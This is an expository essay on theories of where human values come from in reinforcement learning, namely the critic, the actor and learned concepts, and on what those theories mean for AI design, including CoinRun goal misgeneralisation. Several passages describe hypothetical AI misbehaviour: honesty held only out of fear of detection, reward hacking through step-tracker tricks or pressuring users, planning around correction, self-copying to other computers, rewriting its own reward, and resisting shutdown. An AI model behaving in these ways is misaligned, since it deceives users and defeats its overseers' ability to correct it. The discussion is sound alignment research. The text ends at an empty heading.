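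Byrnes plans to examine the research on personality with this question in mind, but has not yet worked out which drives would explain which traits. A commenter on the *Notes* who had looked into the subject warned that little research connects personality to genes or neuroscience, and that Byrnes might find nothing.

Twin studies also seem to count against the idea that upbringing shapes values, because adults who grew up in the same home are often hardly more alike than their genes would predict. Byrnes warns against concluding that experience barely matters, because most families in such studies provide fairly similar childhoods. Larger differences in experience can matter a lot. Attitudes to slavery have changed enormously over the centuries, and children who grew up in severely neglectful orphanages suffered lasting harm. An AI system's experience could differ from a human childhood much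 more than ordinary childhoods differ from each other.

### Designing the reward function

On this account, if an AI system learned as the brain does, its values would come from its experience and the reward function its designers chose. A small change to the reward function can change the result completely. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), based on a short talk by Byrnes, gives the example of AlphaZero, which learns to win board games because it receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If its designers swapped the two numbers, it would become extremely good at losing.

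A reward function for honesty is much harder to write. Byrnes argues that punishing a system for lying, which seems sensible, is in practice the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, which seems dangerous, because the designers can punish only the lies they detect. He complains that reinforcement learning textbooks give a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and hundreds of pages to maximising it. He adds that neuroscientists interested in AI largely ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks the brain computes reward.

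Some readers disputed his reasons for expecting such systems. Byrnes had contrasted the week or so a person takes to learn to drive with the 15 years and $5 billion that engineers spent teaching an AI system. One commenter replied that people had spent over a century redesigning cars and roads to suit human drivers, and that tens of millions of people had died in the process. Another thought that previous experience and well-designed roads explained most of the gap and reward functions explained little of it.

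A third asked why anyone believes that the brain does reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that this is controversial and depends on the definition. Few would deny that the brain does it if the term only means that animals repeat actions that have turned out well, but the brain doesn't run the algorithms that AI researchers now use. That broad definition is enough to make innate rewards important, but not to show that the brain has the critic he describes.

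*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers the effects of giving an AI system Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward alone might lead a very powerful system to put everyone on a heroin drip, since that would maximise their apparent pleasure. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the system take pride in respecting people's wishes and following their norms. He would leave out the hostile versions of these rewards by making the system treat everyone as a friend.

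A commenter doubted that the friendly and hostile versions could be separated so easily, and expected a more capable system to resist the attempt. Byrnes sees a related risk that a system lacking a major human emotion altogether would be unable to recognise that emotion in people by the method he describes.

He discusses three further problems at length:

- The system might sympathise with the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A commenter added that its sympathy might fade with distance, so that foreigners counted for less than compatriots.
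- Its honesty might depend on some chance of getting caught. Byrnes notices that when a lie tempts him, he imagines somebody finding him out. A system powerful enough to be sure of escaping detection might have no such thought. He replies to himself that he takes pride in honesty even when nobody would mind the lie, and concludes that honesty of this kind is possible but not automatic.
- A system that both wanted people to feel pleasure and respected their norms might gradually change the norms until they allowed the heroin drip. Byrnes thinks that a system with enough foresight could notice and object to this, if the two rewards were in the right balance. He doesn't know what that balance is.

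Approval also has the same danger as the punishment for lying. A system can win approval by seeming honest without being honest, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn. He therefore prefers to start from a reward that is not social. A person who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, a system that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes recognises this temperament in himself and wonders whether that is why the idea appeals to him. It is his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail.

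Designers would also have to choose the system's experience. Byrnes argues that a loving family would not be enough without the right innate drives, since people have raised wolves and chimpanzees at home with violent results. Herd and several colleagues have suggested installing human-like drives first and then raising the system in a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but might be too slow. A system that learned 1,000 times faster than a person could get through 20 years of experience in about a week, but not if it had to wait for humans to reply. He suggests it could learn mostly by watching videos.

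### When to stop correcting the Assessors

Even with a good reward function, designers must decide when, if ever, to stop training. Suppose they build a detector for honest statements and use it to train the Assessor that makes honesty feel good to the system. Byrnes sees problems with both stopping this training and continuing it indefinitely.

If the training continues, the system will eventually invent something the detector was not built for. It might find a way of presenting true statistics that misleads people while the detector still registers honesty, and the Assessor would then learn to rate misleading statistics highly. If the training stops, the Assessor keeps its old reactions while the concepts behind them change. A system that had learned to feel good about saying only what it believed might come to think about belief so differently that the old reaction would no longer pick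 out honesty.

Values raise a similar dilemma. If designers fix none of a system's values, they can't predict what it will want after major changes in technology and understanding. If they fix some, such as the belief that torture is bad, they prevent moral progress and may produce a system that copes badly with anything new.

For both dilemmas, Byrnes tentatively prefers to let learning continue, partly because human societies already live with that risk. He hopes that a system with foresight would try to preserve the values most important to it. Herd, by contrast, plans to set a predicted value once and then worry about drift. In Byrnes's approach, the reward function would keep retraining the critic, so any mistakes in the reward function would keep affecting the critic.

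One commenter proposed making a system's values matter less by training it to prefer a small, certain gain to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied that if people had to approve the system's plans, it would have a reason to offer plans that sounded good rather than plans that worked. He added that if people let it act without approval, taking over might no longer be a gamble. The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw, but still thought the proposal could work if people handed most decisions to such systems early.

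Another commenter suggested that a system should predict where a change to its own values would lead before accepting it. It could then reject a change that would end in torture, because torture is bad by its current values. But the same check would protect any bad values the system started with, so the commenter thought it would need reasonably good values at the outset and some motivation, independent of its own predictions, to defer to human feedback.

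## Accounts that place human values outside the critic

Herd and Byrnes disagree about how often innate circuits override the critic, but both give the critic a large role in determining what people want. Other researchers also start from reward but place values outside the critic. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, values belong to the actor, the part that selects thoughts and actions. Beren Millidge suggested in 2023 that values are mostly concepts in the world model, learned from language and culture.

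### How a reward builds a shard

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then working, gives the example of a woman who decides to spend time with a friend and tells a joke. When the friend smiles, the woman receives reward. Her brain then works out which thoughts led to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and strengthens them so that they come up more readily in similar situations. Over time she acquires a "friendship-shard", an influence that draws her towards the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

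This might work as follows, using invented numbers. The woman leaves the office and sees her friend across the street. At first she feels a pull of 0.2 towards crossing and 0.5 towards going straight home, so she goes home. One day the friend calls her over and laughs at her joke, an unexpected reward of 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, the pull towards crossing rises to 0.7, so the next time she sees her friend, she crosses without being called. When the friend isn't there, that pull stays inactive and she goes home as before.

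Usually several shards are active at once, and their combined strength settles the decision. In an interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, the host Daniel Filan mentioned people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope explained this as a conflict between shards that different contexts activate. Suppose the sight of an Oreo produces a pull of 5 towards eating it, against 3 towards staying fit. When the person is planning the week's shopping, the pull of the Oreo is only 1, so the pull towards fitness is stronger and they don't buy any. Pope argued that someone who gave Oreos and fitness fixed values would weigh one against the other and have no reason to keep Oreos out of reach.

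This is a good argument against fixed values, but the smoker who makes sure in advance that no cigarettes will be available behaves the same way, and critics that discount the future at different rates can explain that. A better test would hold the delay constant, for example by putting the Oreos within reach in either a clear jar or an opaque one. If people ate more from the clear jar, discounting alone would not explain it, though a critic that took the sight of the Oreo as an input still could.

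Filan also questioned Pope's suggestion that philosophical reflection rarely affects food choices. Filan is a vegan who turns down meat he would find tasty, so a fairly abstract principle governs what he orders. Pope answered that Filan was unusual, and that people may learn a liking for symmetry in their beliefs, which leads some of them to extend their concern for people to animals, though he wasn't certain of this. In *Shard Theory*, the pseudonymous ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research on learning and found that its emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences that could make values less local. Filan's veganism looks like such an influence, since it applies even in restaurants he has never visited before.

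### Plans that never come to mind

Pope's account of values covers both how people judge plans against each other and which plans occur to them in the first place. Judging plans is the sort of work Herd gives to the critic. But values also affect what people think of before they judge anything. Someone asked how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out.

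The critic claim does little to explain why some options never come to mind. If an honest person is asked an awkward question and no lie occurs to them, their critic never compares a lie with the truth. The critic may have trained them earlier to stop thinking of lies, as Herd says of habits, but their honesty would now operate outside the critic.

Filan objected that what comes to mind also depends on what is easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that people endorse some of their tendencies and not others, partly because of what other people approve of. Most programmers who are better at Python than JavaScript would happily take a pill that reversed this, but a kind person would not want a pill that made them cruel. This helps to distinguish values from habits. Like the rule about second-order desires, though, it doesn't explain why the endorsement should count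 for more than the tendency.

### Reward as a chisel

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes someone who goes for pizza with friends. On the way, they think that it will be fun to see everyone, that the pizza shop is close, and that it's time to take out their wallet. The taste of the pizza brings reward, which makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. None of the thoughts was about reward, so the person's interest in friends and pizza grows stronger. Turner compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves in a mind. A person would come to care about reward itself mainly if they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

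Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot may eventually work out that it could press the button itself. But training has given it tendencies to find rubbish and pick it up, and repeatedly pressing the button would replace these with a tendency to press buttons. A robot that plans for a tidy room therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring about dogs.

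Textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning as a search for the behaviour that brings the most reward, and mathematicians have proved that some algorithms find it. One of them, value iteration, estimates the value of every situation by repeatedly passing value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward, its value spreads back step by step to the learner's current situation, and the learner goes to find it. Turner points out that real learners don't meet the conditions for such proofs. A machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and most people never try cocaine, so its reward never strengthens the thoughts that lead to it.

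How far the argument covers people is unclear. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, but people also have a world model. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question a reader posted online about the essay, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This puts him closer to Sotala, who connected values with enjoyment, than the rest of the essay suggests.

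Turner argues against the view that learners value reward, which neither Sotala nor Herd holds. Pope goes further and separates values from the scores of any learned evaluator in the brain. He said on AXRP that people don't want brain surgery that would leave them extremely convinced that everything in the world was fine, even though it would raise those scores. He called the score "a tool to shape your behavior". On this view, reward and the critic shape the decision-maker, but a person's values lie in the decision-making itself, in which thoughts come up and how strongly they influence the person's choices.

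The surgery doesn't separate shard theory from the critic claim as well as it seems to. Herd claims that people choose the plans their present critics score highly, not that they try to make the scores as high as possible. Before the operation, a mother's critic would score a future in which her children go hungry while she feels that all is well. It should score that future very low, so she would refuse the surgery on either theory.

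Pope also borrows Byrnes's idea of learned assessors that reward or discourage thoughts. If such an assessor compares two plans while a person is deciding between them, it does what Herd calls the critic's job, and to that extent the dispute is about words. The remaining disagreement is over whether choices are governed by one score that applies to a wide range of them, as Herd supposes, or by many narrow influences, each active in its own contexts.

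### Values learned from culture

Millidge accepts that innate rewards train people's basic behaviour, but he thinks those rewards give little guidance once someone has enough food, water and shelter, as most people in rich countries do most of the time. People then rely on their world model, and ask in effect what someone like them should do. The answer comes from everything they have heard and read, and from watching other people. A newly qualified doctor with a difficult patient can imagine what a good doctor would say and say it, even if she has never been rewarded for saying it.

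On his account, a concept can also acquire a score from related concepts. The brain represents related concepts in similar ways, so a learner that gives one a high score will tend to score the others highly too. Suppose a child's critic scores "good" at 0.8 and scores other concepts in proportion to their similarity to "good". If "honest" starts with a similarity of 0.5, its score is 0.4. After the child has heard the two words together for years, the similarity might be 0.9 and the score 0.72, even though honesty has brought no reward in the meantime. Millidge thinks propaganda exploits this. He also uses it to explain why people who share one political opinion so often share several others that have no logical connection with it.

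A critic that takes its inputs from a world model could raise the score in this way, but the simplest critic, which stores a separate estimate for each cue, could not. Millidge calls the part that produces the scores a reward model, but he describes it as predicting reward from learned concepts, so it is effectively a critic. Herd commented on Millidge's account that his own post had tried to say essentially the same things and that he preferred Millidge's version.

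Herd saw a more substantial disagreement between Millidge and Byrnes over how much of what people value depends on innate reward and how much is arbitrary. He leaned towards Millidge but wasn't sure. Byrnes had replied to Millidge that people who are neither hungry nor cold still care about social status, and that impressing one's friends belongs in the same category of reward as eating when hungry. If so, a comfortable life still includes plenty of innate reward. Byrnes also doubted that language was so important, because people can easily value one meaning of a word without valuing the other, and some find it hard to put their values into words at all.

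Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he had meant abstract concepts in general, which removes much of the second objection. He also agreed that a rise in status is rewarding in itself. But he pointed out that people gain status by living up to whatever the people around them admire, so the same drive leads to very different behaviour in a monastery and on a trading floor. Byrnes could accept all of this, since his Approval Reward works in much the same way. They differ over what researchers should study. Byrnes wants to understand the innate circuits, whereas Millidge thinks the values one would want in an AI system are mostly in the cortex.

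Another commenter thought Millidge had separated the world model from reward too cleanly, because innate tendencies influence what the world model learns. Babies, for example, stare at faces long before they have any practical use for knowing about them. Millidge answered that this mainly speeds up learning, and that a system without such tendencies would still learn about faces from enough data. He may be right about faces, which are everywhere, but it's less obvious that a child with no special interest in people would learn the same things about fairness as other children.

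### Whether children absorb norms without reward

If culture can supply values directly, children should pick up some norms without being rewarded for following them. A commenter raised this idea with Byrnes in a later discussion, drawing on the work of Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people absorb many of their mental tools from the culture around them. At around 8 to 12 months, infants come to understand that hidden objects still exist. The commenter suggested that they learn this from living among adults who treat objects as permanent, and that they might absorb kindness the same way.

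Byrnes doubted the example because nobody has raised children among adults who treat objects as temporary, and it's hard to see what other evidence there could be. He also cited a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if hidden objects still existed. Even if the example held, he thought kindness was different. People in every culture know that they could be unkind, so each kind act is a choice, and people choose according to what they want.

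Byrnes thinks the same is true of imitation. A man who sees his flatmate take an apple from a cabinet may go to the cabinet himself because he already wanted an apple. A teenager may take up skateboarding because the most admired children at school do it. The teenager's desire is new, but Byrnes attributes it to innate social instincts, which make whatever admired people do seem attractive. The commenter largely conceded, but still suspected that what children imitate early could shape their later social drives.

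Byrnes's argument works best when someone considers being unkind, and less well in the cases Pope described, where the alternative never comes to mind. A child from a home where nobody hits knows hitting is possible, but may not think of it during a quarrel over a toy.

Observing ordinary childhood can't show whether children adopt norms because of approval, since the adults who demonstrate a norm nearly always approve of children who follow it. Researchers could instead show children a video of strangers who always stack blue blocks before red ones, then leave each child alone with the blocks. If the children copied the order and also objected when a puppet broke it, approval would be an unlikely explanation. Byrnes could still propose that copying is innately rewarding, but he and Millidge would then agree about what children do and disagree mainly about whether the word "reward" applies.

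### If a critic changed overnight

The accounts make different predictions about a person whose critic suddenly changes. Suppose a woman has always been honest, but overnight her critic's scores for honesty are reversed. It now gives 0.9 to the situation after a lie and 0.1 to the situation after telling the truth. In the morning a colleague asks whether she has finished a report, and she hasn't.

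On Herd's account, if she considers both answers, the lie scores higher and she tells it. She might still tell the truth out of habit if she answers without thinking. But her considered preferences have changed, and honesty should no longer appeal to her when she reflects on it.

In the purest form of shard theory, all her values are in the actor, and she tells the truth. Suppose the pull towards the truth is 1 and the pull towards a lie is 0.4. Her altered critic can change these pulls only through the prediction error. If the predicted value of being asked such a question is 0.5, and no reward follows, the error after she tells the truth is 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. At a learning rate of 0.5, this lowers the pull towards the truth to 0.8. It also lowers the predicted value of being asked to 0.3, so the next error is only −0.2.

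The errors keep halving, and the pull of the truth levels off at 0.6. That is still above the 0.4 pull of lying, so she stays honest. If she then told a single lie for some other reason, the error would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the pull of lying would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and she would lie from then on. This calculation leaves out real rewards, such as the colleague's thanks for a straight answer, which would gradually correct the altered scores. It also leaves out Pope's learned assessors. If they compare plans at the moment of choice, and the change affected them too, his prediction moves much closer to Herd's.

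On Millidge's account, the woman still has the concept of honesty, with all its connections to "right" and "good". If someone asks her what she should do, she says that she should tell the truth, and she can use that answer to make plans. But telling the truth now feels wrong to her, so her behaviour depends on whether she acts on the concept or on the feeling. Over the following months, she might talk herself into a new view of honesty, or the people around her might persuade her to return to the old one.

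| | First morning, if she thinks it over | Later, if nothing corrects the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the critic | She lies and prefers lying | The preference becomes a habit |
| Values in the actor | She tells the truth | She stays honest unless she tries a lie |
| Values in learned concepts | She says that she should tell the truth, but it feels wrong | It depends largely on what she hears and reads |

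None of the experiments and cases so far separates these predictions for a value like honesty. Elliot's case comes closest to the third row, because he kept his moral knowledge, which fits Millidge's view that values survive as concepts. But if people could live by those concepts without a working critic, Elliot should have managed better than he did. The case isn't decisive, because Millidge thinks the prefrontal cortex does the planning, and Elliot's tumour had damaged part of it.

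Neither shard theory nor the simplest critic easily explains why the rats suddenly wanted salt, because no reward had ever strengthened a tendency to gnaw the salt lever. A shard theorist would have to add an innate influence that depends on the state of the body, much as defenders of the critic did.

Researchers could test the accounts in the first two rows by interfering with a suspected critic in animals at different times. If they disturbed it only while a rat was choosing, and withheld the outcome, Herd's account predicts that the current choice would change, whereas it should stay the same if the critic only trains the actor. Both accounts predict that disturbing the critic only when outcomes arrive would change later choices but not the current one. The experiment requires knowing where the critic is, which researchers disagree about, and a clear result with food would not show that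 the same is true of values such as honesty.

### What a designer would do differently

Pope thinks the best way to give an AI system human values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that gives people theirs. He compares this to reproducing a painting. A camera records every visible detail more accurately than a second painter can, but it doesn't capture the brushwork's texture or the smell of the paint. If nobody knows which features matter, the painter's copy is more likely to include some of them. Filan observed that a camera offers finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope answered that the analogy fails there because no working alternative to deep learning corresponds to the camera.

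Pope takes some comfort from people born blind. Their experience differs greatly from other people's, and evolution probably did little to prepare for it, yet their morals are much the same. He concludes that it may be surprisingly easy to learn human morality from different kinds of data. But blind children also have innate human rewards and usually grow up in human families. Their example suggests that sight matters little to morality, but a designer can't learn from it whether a system could do without the rewards or the family.

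Turner advises designers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and to ask instead which thoughts each reward will strengthen during training. If a trainer rewards a robot for tidying up while it is watching the trainer's face for signs of approval, the reward may strengthen the face-watching as much as the tidying. Turner also recommends keeping the reward button away from a system until it can foresee how pressing the button would change it. He has since accepted that language models complicate this advice. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about reward that could be strengthened.

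Millidge would rely mainly on human culture, supplied as data. A language model trained on human writing already has detailed concepts of human values, and he expects those concepts to improve as models grow. He would leave out drives such as the desire for status where possible, because he blames them for much of what makes people dangerous. A system could then learn from the values people profess rather than from how they behave. Designers would then face the harder steps of using reinforcement learning to make the system care about the right concepts, and keeping that concern intact when the system, or someone trying to manipulate it, searches for ways around it.

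One commenter was much less optimistic about values learned from words, arguing that the ideas people repeat most are those that spread well, which may serve a movement or an institution better than its members. A system that learned its values from text could therefore end up favoring whatever ideas spread best. Another commenter rejected building an AI system like a human child, and preferred to use a model of a child to help a quite different system understand what people want.

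Byrnes would still begin with the reward function, because he thinks innate drives determine which parts of a culture a learner takes up. Herd would set the critic's scores directly. If Pope is right, the system could keep coming up with harmful plans after Herd's edit, so engineers would need to check which plans it comes up with, as well as how it scores the plans they show it.

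## AI agents that have a critic

Nobody knows for certain where the brain's critic is, if it has one, and nobody can read its scores. Engineers can find an AI agent's critic and read its scores, so they can check whether the agent pursues what the critic scores highly. Herd's plan to edit a system's values depends on whether it does, but someone first has to decide what the critic should learn to predict.

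### Fixed costs and a trainable critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a design for machines that learn and plan more like animals. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the paper a statement of his vision rather than a technical report.

His system acts to keep its discomfort low. Designers write one part of the discomfort by hand, as a set of intrinsic costs for things like a low battery or a strained joint. These measure how bad the present moment is, and training can't change them. A critic learns to predict how much intrinsic cost will follow. The intrinsic cost is therefore a reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic's output is a predicted value with its sign reversed. The total cost of a situation s is:

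C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

Each IC is a fixed cost and each TC is a prediction learned by the critic. A module called the configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the current task, much as bodily needs set the weights in Millidge's model of the salt-starved rats.

The critic learns from memory. Suppose a robot was far from its charger at two o'clock with its battery at 30%, and by half past two the battery was nearly flat and the intrinsic cost was 5. If the critic had predicted a later cost of 1 from the robot's state at two o'clock, the squared error is 16, and training moves the prediction towards 5. The next time the robot is in a similar position, the critic predicts a higher cost while there is still time to turn back. LeCun presents this as the simplest case and says a critic could also predict a discounted total of later costs. Four months earlier,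 Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had listed exactly how to train the critic among the details still to be worked out.

The system has two ways of choosing what to do. When it plans, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor revises the series until the total is low, carries out the first action or two, and plans again. But planning occupies the world model, which can handle only one task at a time, so the system also trains a policy module to copy the actions that planning has chosen. This module acts from habit, without using the world model or the costs.

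The designers specify the intrinsic costs, and the system learns its world model, critic and habits. LeCun insists that the intrinsic costs must never change, because otherwise the system's behaviour could drift. But the configurator can change their weights. If it set the weight on other people's pain to 0 while a robot hurried to finish a delivery, that cost would have no effect. Designers would therefore have to limit the weights as well as fix the costs.

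The two designs are alike, but LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, while Herd puts the critic there.

### Which costs would make a machine care about people?

LeCun suggests that a robot could find human company and praise rewarding, and people's pain unpleasant. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to program these rewards and penalties. The robot receives images and sounds, and some part of it has to work out from them whether a person is in pain.

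Byrnes sketches one approach, in which people would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. Engineers would train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and add it to the intrinsic costs.

The frozen network would then have to score scenes unlike any that people had rated. Byrnes imagines a system that likes watching films of happy people, starts to edit its own films, and discovers that some strange visual texture greatly raises the network's score. The critic would have a similar problem, since it would have to predict the cost of plans unlike anything the system had done before.

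Planning makes such errors more dangerous because a planner searches for the plan that scores best, and a plan can score well by mistake. Suppose the critic scores one plan in 10,000 far too high. A robot that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan, but one that compares 100,000 will encounter about ten and probably choose one of them. A critic that is accurate enough for a robot that compares few plans may therefore be unsafe in one that compares many.

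Ordinary drives could also bring a system into conflict with people. A robot that dislikes running out of power has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Designers could leave out some drives, but Byrnes thinks a system may need curiosity to learn at all. A curious system has a reason to escape from people who give it nothing interesting to do.

Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind, and that a system would not necessarily pursue the worst way of getting a good score, just as he himself doesn't pursue heroin. His objection shows that the design lacks the part that concern for people depends on, but not that nobody could build that part. LeCun could fairly answer that an early sketch treats every component briefly. Byrnes replies that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, whether it would care about people would not be a detail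 to settle later.

Byrnes made a similar objection to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning. Their preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts agents that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes their plan for the reward function. A neural network could combine some of the world's many measurable signals, such as heart rates, exam results and profits, to suit each user's goal. For a user who wanted to get fitter, these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The combination would then change according to how satisfied the user was.

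In an interview, Silver suggested that this could prevent the hypothetical disaster in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world with them. The system would detect people's distress and switch to a different combination of signals. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes answers that an agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and raise the satisfaction score by pressuring the user. Combining the two measures differently wouldn't help if every available combination rewarded something terrible when an agent pursued it hard enough.

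The user could complain about the paint shaker, and the reward would change. This kind of correction is the best feature of Silver and Sutton's plan, and Byrnes accepts that developers can correct agents by trial and error for now. He expects the method to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Lowering the reward can't stop an agent that has already copied itself to other computers.

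When an agent considers such a plan, the critic's evaluation matters more than the reward function's, because no reward has arrived yet. Byrnes's example is an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the drug's effect. As in Herd's account of refusing heroin, the critic overrides the reward function, but here the person also alters the reward function to match the critic. We approve of the addict's decision, but a machine could alter its designers' reward function in the same way. Making LeCun's intrinsic cost unchangeable by training would not prevent this if the system could rewrite it by other means.

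### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even a correct reward function can teach the wrong goal. They used a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else is rewarded. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

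Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The two teams used different scoring methods, so these percentages don't directly measure the original agent's performance.

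Langosco and colleagues found that the agent sought the coin much more reliably if only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. When Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere.

The same ambiguity could arise in childhood. If honesty always brought a child approval, nothing in the child's experience would distinguish valuing honesty from valuing approval. According to the critic theory, the occasions when honesty was unpopular but turned out well would have an influence far out of proportion to their number.

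Another of Langosco's experiments resembles the way people come to value money for its own sake. The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

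### What the critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic in CoinRun had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin visible and some without. Its predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

That critic predicted reward well in the training levels because the coin was always by the wall, so being near the wall meant the reward was coming soon. But an engineer who compared the images before releasing the agent would have seen a clear warning that it might not care about coins. Herd hopes for this kind of inspection, and it would have worked in this case.

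The critic's scores did not predict what the agent did when the researchers made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest score when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic scored highly, the agent should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked straight through it every time.

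So the reward function gave reward for the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor went right. The actor and the critic learned different things even though they shared the network that interpreted the screen and trained together on the same rewards. The actor had no training in stopping at the wall, because reaching the coin had always ended the level during training.

In the comments on *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd argued that the critic still controls even habits, "minus generalization errors", because it trained them. At the permeable wall, the generalisation error determined everything the agent did.

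This is strong evidence against inferring an agent's goal from its critic alone, at least for agents like this one, but weaker evidence against Herd's account of human deliberation. The CoinRun agent is model-free. It doesn't predict what it would find past the wall and use the critic to score it, so the critic can influence it only through training. A planner would use the critic to score possible outcomes before each move, and with the same scores it might well have stopped at the wall. The space past the wall was also new to both networks, so the critic's low score for it may have meant little.

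### Critics in language models

Early chatbots that learned from human feedback also had a critic, because their developers trained them with PPO, the method Langosco and colleagues used. But PPO uses the critic only during training. The finished chatbot writes its answers with the actor alone, so editing the critic at that point would not change them, and developers can discard it.

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method called GRPO that removes the critic from training as well. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average score replaces the critic's estimate. For example, if two of four answers to a maths problem are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, the average is 0.5. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores, which here is also 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong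 ones get −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The method gives every word in an answer the same credit, so when a correct answer contains a pointless detour, the method reinforces the detour too. A good critic that scored each word, as in the earlier example of the burn, could single out the detour.

Developers give this up partly to save memory. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel gave a second reason, which he attributed to DeepSeek's R1 paper. There are so many possible routes to a solution that it may be hard to learn how promising a half-finished attempt is. Patel added that a model writing code often has a wrong idea, then goes back and changes something. So a low score halfway through could be misleading.

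Sutskever thought this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. If a model with a critic found after a thousand steps that an approach was unpromising, it could learn at once not to choose that approach in similar situations, without waiting for a grade on its final answer. In November 2025 he said that value functions did not play a very prominent role, but that he fully expected developers to use them in future, if they weren't already. Even so, he thought a critic only makes learning more efficient, and that a system without one could do all the same things, more slowly.

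If he is right, the main reason to copy the brain's critic in AI systems is that it speeds up learning. Fast learning may have mattered a great deal in evolution, since an animal can't make thousands of attempts at escaping from a predator, but developers can let a model attempt the same maths problem as many times as they can afford.

Patel pointed out that developers already ask one language model to judge another's work, and that this could count as a value function. That depends on whether the judge estimates how a half-finished answer will turn out, as a critic does, or only grades finished ones.

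A language model might also contain something like a critic even if nobody built one separately. When a model abandons a line of reasoning, its internal activity presumably reflects that the reasoning was going badly. Researchers can look for this by training a small network, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the model's answer will be right. A successful probe would show only that the information is present. To show that the information works like a critic, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the model then gave up on good approaches or persisted with bad ones. Even then, they would have found only a prediction about getting the right answer, which is very different from valuing honesty.

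Chatbots seem to get most of their human-like behaviour from learning to predict human text, which they do before any reinforcement learning. Byrnes points out that this training turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that has learned that people usually apologise at a certain point in a conversation will write an apology there. He thinks people, by contrast, imitate others only when they want to. He therefore takes a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence of real kindness, with several caveats, but would not trust the agents Silver and Sutton describe in the same way.

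On this view, chatbots are the closest thing to a working example of Millidge's idea that values can come from culture. They show that a machine can acquire many of a considerate person's habits without a critic that rates consideration highly, but not that people acquire them the same way. Byrnes expects the protection to weaken as reinforcement learning takes over more of the training.

### What editing a critic would change

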